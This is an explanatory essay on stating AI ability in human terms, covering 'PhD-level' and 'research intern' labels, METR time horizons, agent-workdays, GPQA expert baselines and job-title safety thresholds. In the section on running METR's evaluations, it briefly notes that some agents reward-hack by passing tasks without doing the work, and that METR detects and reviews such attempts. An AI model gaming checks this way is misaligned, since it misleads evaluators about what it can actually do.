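# Measuring AI capability in human expert equivalents, and where the units fail

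## What does it mean to state an AI's ability in human terms?

People who build, test or write about artificial intelligence often describe a system by comparing it with a person. They call a model "PhD-level", say how long a skilled human would need for the longest jobs it can finish, or count its effort in workers. A *human-equivalent unit* is any measure that states an AI's ability by reference to people. Companies now set goals in these units, and journalists report progress in them. Forecasters also use them to estimate the arrival of *automated research*, meaning AI systems that do AI research with little or no human labour.

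### One model, three descriptions

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three months people had described it, or the pool of AI agents around it, in all three ways. (An agent is an AI model running with tools such as a code editor, so that it can carry a task through many steps.)

A *level label* describes an AI by human rank or job. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a hands-on review from launch day, called the model an automated AI engineer and priced it at under $6 an hour. It also reported the view of OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that Astra was at last the automated research intern he had wanted. Three days later, OpenAI officially adopted the label in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that, by the company's own measurements, it now had a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported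 the announcement to business readers.

Calling a model "intern-level" means that it could substitute for an intern: given the same work, it should produce roughly what an intern would. For example, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, an earlier model, over a human research intern. Outside evaluators also use such labels, sometimes to report that models fall short of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met its "employee standard".

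*Human time* is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete a task successfully. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to express a model's *time horizon*, which is the human time of tasks that the model completes with a given probability (50% unless otherwise stated). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, drew on press coverage of METR's latest results and wrote that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The coverage was based on METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to the speed of AI research.

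A week-long time horizon refers to a work week for a human, and the model may well finish far sooner. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's reference page for the measure, explains that the horizon expresses how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The worker count also comes from OpenAI. Its unit is the *agent-workday*, which is eight hours of running time by an AI agent, regardless of what the agent achieves. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. The figure includes most of the coding agents used there, regardless of which model they ran on, so it describes agent use across the organisation more than it describes Astra.

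The ratio compares two amounts of time, but it is easily mistaken for a headcount. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that the number may sound like three additional researchers. OpenAI also repeated the figure in an essay on its business to illustrate how much more work becomes worth doing once agents can take it on.

The word "hour" has two meanings in this field. A time horizon measures hours of a person's work at the task, while an agent-workday measures hours of the machine's running time. The definition of an agent-workday doesn't relate the two.

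Of these units, human time has spread most widely. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, foxphilip recommended METR's chart of time horizons to any official with time to follow only one indicator, and noted that it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* listed researchers, engineers and businesspeople among those who share the chart. It also quoted the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, as saying that METR's test was the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

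### Why people do not simply report test scores

The older way to describe a model's ability is to give its score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. MMLU, for example, is a long multiple-choice exam on subjects including history, computer science, genetics and international law. The score is the percentage of right answers, and random guessing earns 25%.

Outsiders can do little with such numbers. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. A reader who doesn't already know the index can see how the models rank, but not whether a two-point difference is trivial or as large as the gap between model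 generations.

Percentage scores depend on the conditions of the test. For example, EconoTimes (2026) reported that the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, recorded two scores for Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a different connection.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them may be noise. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Newer benchmarks can saturate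 quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores at launch as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two tests can't be compared directly. According to Timothy B. Lee, Google's Gemini 3.1 led Humanity's Last Exam, the successor to MMLU, in April 2026 with 44.7%. GPT-3 had scored almost exactly the same on MMLU six years earlier. Nobody believes the two models are about equally able, but the percentages don't show how far apart they are.

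*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, treats this as the most serious weakness of existing benchmarks. It also objects that many benchmarks consist of artificial tasks that nobody would pay for, and that the makers of some, such as Humanity's Last Exam, choose questions because current models fail them. This biases any comparison with people, because a low early score partly reflects how the makers picked the questions.

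Measuring tasks by how long they take people avoids the break in the record, because a two-second task and a three-hour task lie on the same scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage software tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could manage tasks that take about three hours. Unlike benchmark percentages, these times can be divided to compare difficulty, and Timothy B. Lee calculated that GPT-5's tasks were 5,400 times "harder" (his quotation marks).

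Supporters and critics agree that human time is an appealing unit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called it the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart misleads, but conceded that it had for years been one of the clearest ways to communicate rapid AI progress.

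### Some terms from measurement

Stating an AI's ability in human terms requires a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks the AI receives. The people who supply it are called *baseliners*. One task in METR's collection is to speed up a program for testing stock-trading strategies by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips. METR hired programmers, timed them, and found a baseline of about eight hours. A model that succeeds at this task has therefore done work that takes a skilled person about a working day.

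Scales differ in what they let us conclude. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may have lost by a step or by a lap. On an *interval scale*, equal steps mean equal amounts. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in heat. An order is enough to say which of two models is better, but Lewis argues that anyone who wants to say AI is speeding up, or that a new model was a big leap, needs an interval scale of capability.

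Even an interval scale does not support the claim that one value is twice another, which requires a zero that means none of the quantity. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Working time has a true zero, but it is unclear whether ability does.

*Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures the quality it is supposed to measure. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, but some of its questions are faulty. A model could score 99% only by reproducing wrong answers from the marking key, and knowing more law or genetics would not help it do that. The top few points of the scale therefore measure something other than knowledge, however carefully the marking is done. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) located the issue in the relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for an AI, in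 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Statisticians have a standard tool for estimating difficulty called *item response theory*, a set of methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the record of who got what right. If twenty models attempt the same hundred problems, a problem that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves many difficult problems gets a high ability estimate. Both estimates are on the same scale, so a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its ability and the problem's difficulty.

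That scale has no natural unit. Its zero and step size can be chosen freely, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the index on which Astra scored 166 is one such scale. Nguyen and Fithian saw METR's key idea as tying ability to something people already understand outside the test. They noted that the Lexile Framework, used in teaching reading, had earlier done something similar for readers' ability. Epoch AI chose not to tie its index to anything external, which lets it merge many benchmarks into one number but makes that number harder to interpret.

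### What every human-equivalent unit takes for granted

Anyone who relies on a level label, a time horizon or a worker count makes the same three assumptions.

A comparison with "a person" is meaningful only if readers know which person. METR's human baseliners are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without prior context, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. When an AI is labelled an intern or a doctoral graduate, readers have to rely on their own idea of such a person. Worker counts compare AI with humans as a ratio, so they also need a reference human. In OpenAI's figures, a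 "researcher" is any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

**Equal steps mean equal amounts.** For time horizons, where the step is usually a doubling, this assumption makes the move from two-hour to four-hour tasks the same gain in ability as the move from twenty hours to forty. Popular accounts often leave the assumption unstated. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's measurement of growth in task length as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. With worker counts, the assumption is that the tenth agent-workday adds as much as the first. Level labels only rank abilities, but people infer the distances between levels once dates are attached. OpenAI had its research intern in September 2026 and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Judging the company's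 speed from those two dates requires an assumption about how far it is from intern to researcher.

Kwa and colleagues had models attempt 170 tasks from METR's original collection, which took people from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and the models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. A reader who hears "a work week" and thinks of a week of legal drafting, or of work on a large project with colleagues and shifting aims, is assuming that this relation also holds for tasks nobody measured. METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

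The other units need the same step. A "PhD-level" label based on exam questions is informative to an employer only if the model can also do the rest of what people with doctorates do. Converting 3.1 agent-workdays into extra researchers assumes that agents' effort counts for as much across a researcher's whole job as it does where the agents now spend it. According to OpenAI's own breakdown, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce.

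## What would make "PhD-level" or "research intern" a checkable claim?

A claim about a model's level is checkable if someone can say beforehand what observation would show it to be false. "This model scores above 70% on that exam" already meets this standard. "This model is PhD-level" could meet it once someone specifies which abilities of a person with a doctorate the label covers, in how many fields, and how often the model may fail before the label no longer applies.

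### The argument over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a briefing before the launch that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, but that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". A month earlier, Elon Musk had called the newest version of his chatbot Grok "better than PhD level in everything".

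At the launch itself, Altman went further and compared GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* quotes this alongside a reply from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis called such talk "nonsense". He said current systems had some capabilities at PhD level, but not in general, and a chatbot could still get high school maths or simple counting wrong if someone phrased the question a certain way. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that he said again, at a later summit in New Delhi, that AI had not matched human intelligence.

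Nobody can refute Altman's statement from the briefing, because he was describing how a conversation felt to him, but a single area in which GPT-5 does worse than a specialist would refute his claim at the launch. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), was more modest than either. The phrase "PhD‑level intelligence" appears there in a passage about the model's tone, where OpenAI says that using it should be more like chatting with a helpful friend.

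Hassabis and Altman could look at the same test results and still disagree, because most of their dispute is over the words "any" and "general". But Hassabis's standard also needs a number, because people with doctorates make arithmetic slips, and a rule that one school-level mistake disqualifies you would disqualify nearly all of them. He seems to mean that a person who can solve a hard problem will nearly always solve an easy one, and that models' successes don't follow this pattern. You could test that by giving models and doctoral students the same mixture of hard and easy problems and comparing how often each group fails an easy one after solving a hard one.

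### Two attempts at a definition

In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow set knowledge aside, since anyone can look things up, and proposed defining the term as "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". Many doctoral programmes already test this by giving candidates a list of papers in advance and then examining them orally on it.

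Under this definition, failing the oral exam would refute the label. Fortnow ran a small version of the exam by questioning GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't. The answers were a little more technical than he would have liked, but he thought the model would probably have passed.

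Two papers from one examiner's own subject are weak evidence of expertise in "any area", and stronger evidence would require many examiners. One of Fortnow's readers also commented that oral exams work well for people because people can't remember a great deal without understanding it. A language model may be able to, in which case the same performance is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student, and the same exam has less construct validity for models.

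Fortnow also acknowledged that he had left out the significant original research a doctorate requires, and that he had not got any language model to make real progress on an open question. He concluded that the models might have PhD-level expertise but could not replace the students who do the research. Another reader suggested including research in the definition, so that a PhD-level system is one that a supervisor can direct to write a thesis with results that a respectable journal would publish. This definition is stricter and seemed vaguer to me on first reading, but it leaves the judging to the journals.

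Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, set a different bar in a post that FlowingData quotes. He wrote that a doctorate takes tenacity, which models have as long as someone pays for the computing, and he did not think it required exceptional intelligence. But he thought models could not "actually reason", reflect on themselves, or build and update an accurate mental model of their topic. Most importantly, in his view, they could not deal with a set of facts that few people had encountered or written about.

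Much of this is hard to check. A sceptic can always say that a model solved a problem without actually reasoning, and no output could prove otherwise. The requirement Wilke thought most important is much easier to test, because you can give the system an unsolved problem. AI systems have since passed that test in mathematics, so the checkable part of his case against the label has failed in at least one field.

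### What doctoral experts score on GPQA

The best-known evidence for "PhD-level" is an exam result. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, reported that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

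Experts who held or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% on the questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that their score rises to 74% after discounting errors the experts identified. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

Most companies report results on a subset called Diamond, which has 198 questions. A question got into Diamond if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered wrongly. Several "expert scores" now circulate for these two sets:

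| Score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled people outside their field, with web access | Full set |
| 65% | Experts in the question's field | Full set |
| 74% | The same experts, discounting errors they identified | Full set |
| 69.7% | Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond |

People often attach these numbers to the wrong questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints the full set's 65% and 34% beside results for Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives 65% at the top of its page and 69.7% further down, and attributes the second figure to the original GPQA paper. *FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, also attributes an expert baseline of 70% to that paper. That number matches the score from OpenAI's own test, which Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives as just under 70%.

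The experts' score on the full set doesn't apply to Diamond, because their answers helped decide which questions Diamond includes. If experts have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a set and a 40% chance in the other half, their average is 65%. Keeping only the questions that two experts both got right would leave about 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. A third, equally able expert would score about 82% on the remaining questions, while the two whose answers selected them would score 100%.

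The rule about non-experts probably has the opposite effect and lowers expert scores, since it removes questions that outsiders can answer, which are likely to be easier for experts too. So nobody can work out the right expert score for Diamond from the full set's 65%. Measuring it requires giving the questions to new people, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI's announcement describes those people only as experts with PhDs, and their scores depend heavily on how closely their specialities matched the questions.

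Experts scored 65% on GPQA questions in their own field and 34% on questions outside it. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that the test doesn't measure reasoning, because it is designed to be too hard for generalists. A chemist answering a physics question has the degree and the research training but still counts as a non-expert. If one scientist took the entire exam, with equal numbers of questions from the three subjects, and scored 65% in their own subject and 34% in the other two, their total would be about 44%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in 2023.

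On this rough estimate, GPT-4 already scored close to what a single person with a doctorate would. The 65% is the score of a panel in which each question goes to someone from the right field, and models took roughly another year to pass it. "PhD-level" could refer to either comparison, so the date models reached it depends on which one is meant.

An average can also hide large differences between the three subjects. On single attempts, o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond overall, but 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Its lead over the recruited experts therefore came largely from physics. OpenAI said the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

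Current models score higher than all of these experts. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. The best model from any other company, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is two questions behind at 95.3%. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores have saturated. Its final table lists GPT OSS 20B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, at 68.9%. That is less than two questions below the score of OpenAI's experts, so if matching them on this exam were enough to make a model "PhD-level", GPT OSS 20B would almost qualify.

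Even the same model can score above or below the line, depending on the run. Inspect Evals recorded 65.2% for GPT-5.1 and Vals AI recorded 86.6%, probably because the two runs allowed it different amounts of reasoning. A checkable version of the claim would therefore have to name the questions, the experts and the settings, which would reduce it to a test score.

### Grade equivalents and mental age

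Schools have had a similar problem for about a century. Many standardised tests convert a pupil's marks into a *grade equivalent*, the school grade whose typical pupil would get the same marks on that test. If a fourth-grader gets a grade equivalent of 7 in arithmetic, the parents may reasonably wonder whether the child should move up three years.

A seventh-grade score on a test of fourth-grade arithmetic means that the child did as well on it as a typical seventh-grader would, not that the child can do seventh-grade math. Such a test has little or no seventh-grade material on it, so the child may never have seen a negative number or a ratio. The publisher may not have given the test to seventh-graders, because publishers often estimate scores for the outer grades by extending a curve from the grades they did test. The steps between grades are also uneven, because pupils improve more slowly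 in later years, so a couple of extra right answers can raise the score by a whole grade.

*Mental age* is constructed the same way. In 1908 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon grouped tasks by the age at which most children could do them, and a child who managed the tasks typical of eight-year-olds had a mental age of eight. A bright six-year-old and a slow ten-year-old could both have a mental age of eight, possibly by passing different tasks, and nobody would expect them to be alike in other ways. The measure also doesn't work for adults, because performance on such tasks stops rising steadily with age. A mental age of forty therefore has no clear meaning, and modern intelligence tests compare people with others of their own age.

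A model with an expert's score on GPQA has done as well as doctoral experts on questions they can answer in a sitting, but the test doesn't cover most of what people learn during a doctorate. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built a benchmark that comes closer to testing the rest. Scientists wrote research subproblems that should take at least three to five hours, with a ten-point marking scheme on which seven points counted as success. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25% of them, compared with 77% on a companion set of olympiad-style questions. Its predecessor, GPT-5, also got 25% on the research problems, although GPT-5.2 scored six percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, according to Vals AI.

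These results are from late 2025, and newer models may do much better. The makers also discarded or altered problems on which OpenAI's models scored highly, which lowered the 25%. Still, the results show that a model can improve on the exam without improving on the research problems, just as a pupil's grade equivalent can rise without any seventh-grade lessons.

The analogy with school is limited because AI systems did not learn through a sequence of grades. Children meet arithmetic in roughly the same order, so a teacher can at least infer from a grade equivalent of 7 that a child is strong in the earlier material. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the habit of ranking machines and people on a single scale, which places a narrow AI system below humans even though it does some tasks better than any human.

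A label like "PhD-level" can claim too much for AI on one task and too little on another, whereas a grade equivalent misleads parents in only one direction. In 2026 Anthropic posted a proof, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that an internal model found a counterexample that mathematicians had missed, and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Calling this "PhD-level" mathematics would understate it. Yet the models in Hong's test all fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard. The proof came from a different, unreleased model, so the two results don't describe a single system, but they do show how widely AI abilities can vary at one time.

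### When has a system earned a job title?

FlowingData doubted that most people wanted a PhD-level assistant, which it said would answer questions with more questions and take five to seven years to return with something uncertain. It said most people want "a diligent intern". By then, OpenAI had begun planning for one. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Altman said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

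When OpenAI declared the first goal met, it said that such a system "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The definition covers tasks that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". This definition is more precise than anything in the argument over GPT-5, mainly because it adds a second unit, human time.

The claim would still be hard to prove wrong. "Can carry out" comes with no success rate, so a few successes might satisfy it and no single failure would count against it. If an agent fails, someone can say that the task was not well defined. "Under human direction" doesn't limit how much direction the agent gets, and by OpenAI's own figures, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Human interns also get help, but a supervisor who had to step in every hour would eventually say that the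 intern wasn't doing the job.

OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". The announcement reports spending on agents, numbers of experiments, types of work and success rates, without saying which of these showed the goal had been met or what value would have meant failure. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The claim could still be true, as OpenAI has better access to the evidence than anyone else, and it called its measurements preliminary. But outsiders have to take the result largely on trust, whereas a doctoral candidate's work is judged by examiners the university appoints and an intern's by a supervisor.

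A company could make the "research intern" claim checkable without much new science. It could give the agent fifty projects that last summer's interns worked on, with the same written instructions and the same number of meetings with a supervisor. Researchers would then decide which work they would accept, without knowing whether an intern or the agent had done it. If the company published the pass mark beforehand and let an outsider choose the projects, readers would know what "intern" meant and what result would refute the claim. The result would apply only to that company's interns and that kind of project.

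The goal for March 2028 is less definite. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. This description gives no task length, and both the intern and the researcher work under people. The more useful part of the definition comes from Kahn (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the researcher, unlike the intern, could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. On that reading, one could refute the claim by showing that people still choose the questions. Tests of research judgement such as *TasteVal* (2026), which gives AI systems and human experts equal budgets, would then be directly relevant.

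OpenAI's current intern also differs from a human one in its purpose. Jungco described it as a parallel execution layer, in which people decide what needs doing and many agents take on bounded pieces. Companies take on human interns partly to find out who might become a researcher, and the interns learn as they go. The title suggests that the software will also learn on the job and become a researcher in March 2028, but nothing in the definition supports that.

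### Job titles as safety thresholds

AI companies also use job titles in their safety frameworks, in which they commit to stronger protections once a model reaches a given level of ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model whose impact was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the same period had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

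The two thresholds require different evidence, though they sound like adjacent job levels. OpenAI's threshold concerns the effect on existing staff, so a model might reach it by making everyone much faster at coding, even if it couldn't hold any job by itself. To check it, you would measure *uplift*, or how much faster or better people work with the AI than without it. Anthropic's threshold concerns replacement. The word "fully" makes it demanding, because a model falls short if there is any essential part of the job it can't do. "Remote-only" excludes everything that needs a body, and "at Anthropic" limits the comparison to Anthropic's own entry-level researchers. Of all the labels discussed here, Anthropic's comes closest to specifying its reference person.

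There is a good case for defining thresholds by job title. A job title covers the whole job, including the parts nobody has turned into a test. GPQA went from difficult to saturated in under three years, and a framework that had tied its protections to a GPQA score would have triggered them long before models could do a scientist's work. Companies can also write a job title into a policy years before anyone knows how to measure the ability. If they waited for an exact measure, they might have no threshold when a dangerous model arrives.

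OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 shows that a vague threshold can still guide a decision. For biological weapons, the company's "High" level refers to a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm, and "novice" is as loose a label as "PhD". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model met the threshold, but it treated the model as if it did and switched on the required safeguards. It could do this because its rule in practice was to act when it could not be sure that the model fell short. If the model did fall short, the result was some unnecessary caution.

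The same looseness is much less acceptable in an announcement of success. Someone who tells the public that a system *is* an intern or an expert has to show it, so uncertainty should count against them, whereas with a safety threshold it should count in favour of acting. The same label can therefore be precise enough to justify safeguards but too vague to support a claim of success.

This helps only if whoever applies the threshold is willing to apply it. A company gains publicity by declaring its model a research intern, but takes on costs and delays by declaring that the model has crossed a line in its safety framework. Companies have mostly made both decisions themselves. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.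 An auditor could not work from "mid-career" or "entry-level" alone. The company would have to specify which tasks make up the job, how much help is allowed and how often the model must succeed.

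## How is a time horizon computed from human working hours?

METR's time horizon is more specific than a job title because it is defined by a list of tasks, a rule for marking each one, and a success rate. To compute a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on the tasks and has the model attempt each task several times. It then finds the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success drops to 50%.

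### Building the tasks

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps in a software developer's work that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script (a small program of system commands) from their names. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which could do few longer tasks.

Another 97 tasks, nearly all from METR's collection HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the person or AI has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, they have to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. The remaining seven tasks are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. David Rein, a co-author of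 the paper, described a problem in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that starts from a neural network with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. The task is to work out how to repair them.

A program marks every attempt, so METR can only use tasks whose results it can check. Rein gave this as one reason for concentrating on software, since it is hard to write code that judges whether fiction is good. He also said the risks METR worries about most depend on AI ability in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, and that AI companies have put more effort into these areas than into others.

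METR also defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them all in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

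Without this rule, the measure would be easy to inflate. If a person needs five seconds to add one number to a running total, adding a million numbers would take them about eight working months, so an ordinary spreadsheet would have a time horizon that long.

### Timing people

METR generally gives the people who attempt its tasks the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original suite, it collected more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in nearly all attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. METR had no human baseline for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates of how long a person would take.

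The measured time depends heavily on who does the task. Rein gave the example of a short program to process a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30 minutes. He said METR wants people with relevant expertise because a random person would not normally do such tasks, so their time would be a poor guide to what the AI could take over in practice.

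When several people succeed at the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this means multiplying the times and taking the square root. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein explained that METR didn't want people who take much longer than others to dominate the result. In a note METR published nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would have made the task times about 25% longer.

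METR doesn't count failed attempts towards a task's time. Rein agreed that an expert's failure is evidence of difficulty, but thought METR would need more people per task to make good use of it. For the RE-Bench problems, METR instead fixes the time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the more basic worry that if METR times only the people who succeed, two tasks can look equally difficult even when far fewer people can do one of them. For example, multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes for people who can do it, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for the far smaller number who know how.

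Rein replied that METR does want to factor out expertise. He said models could already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He hoped that time, once separated from expertise, would track something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative. A time horizon therefore leaves out much of what people mean by "PhD-level". A task that takes a specialist fifteen minutes counts as a fifteen-minute task, even if the specialist needed ten years of training to do it.

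### Running the AI

METR builds an agent by connecting the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Staff first test the agent on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. They then run it six times on each task in the main suite (eight in the original paper), limiting its time and how much text it can process.

Some agents find a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

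METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a numerical score, METR uses a pass mark that represents human performance. For HCAST tasks, this is the target the baseliners had to reach. METR also gives less weight to similar tasks so that one large family doesn't dominate the result. In a family of nine, each task counts one third as much as a standalone task, so the whole family counts as three tasks.

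Strictly speaking, a time horizon describes a model together with its scaffold, so changing the scaffold can change the result. In January 2026 METR switched to different testing software. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that, on the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 really had done somewhat better with the old software.

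### Fitting the success curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's passes and fails. It needs a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount every time the task doubles in length:

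log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The term log₂(human time) rises by 1 each time the human time doubles, so *b* is how much the log-odds fall with each doubling. Changing *a* moves the whole curve towards longer or shorter tasks. Logistic regression finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the model's passes and fails.

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero. The horizon is therefore the human time at which *a* equals *b* × log₂(human time), or 2 to the power *a*/*b*. Kwa and colleagues include the horizon directly in the equation, so the log-odds depend on the difference between the logarithms of the horizon and the task's length.

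Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Each doubling of the task's length then halves the odds:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

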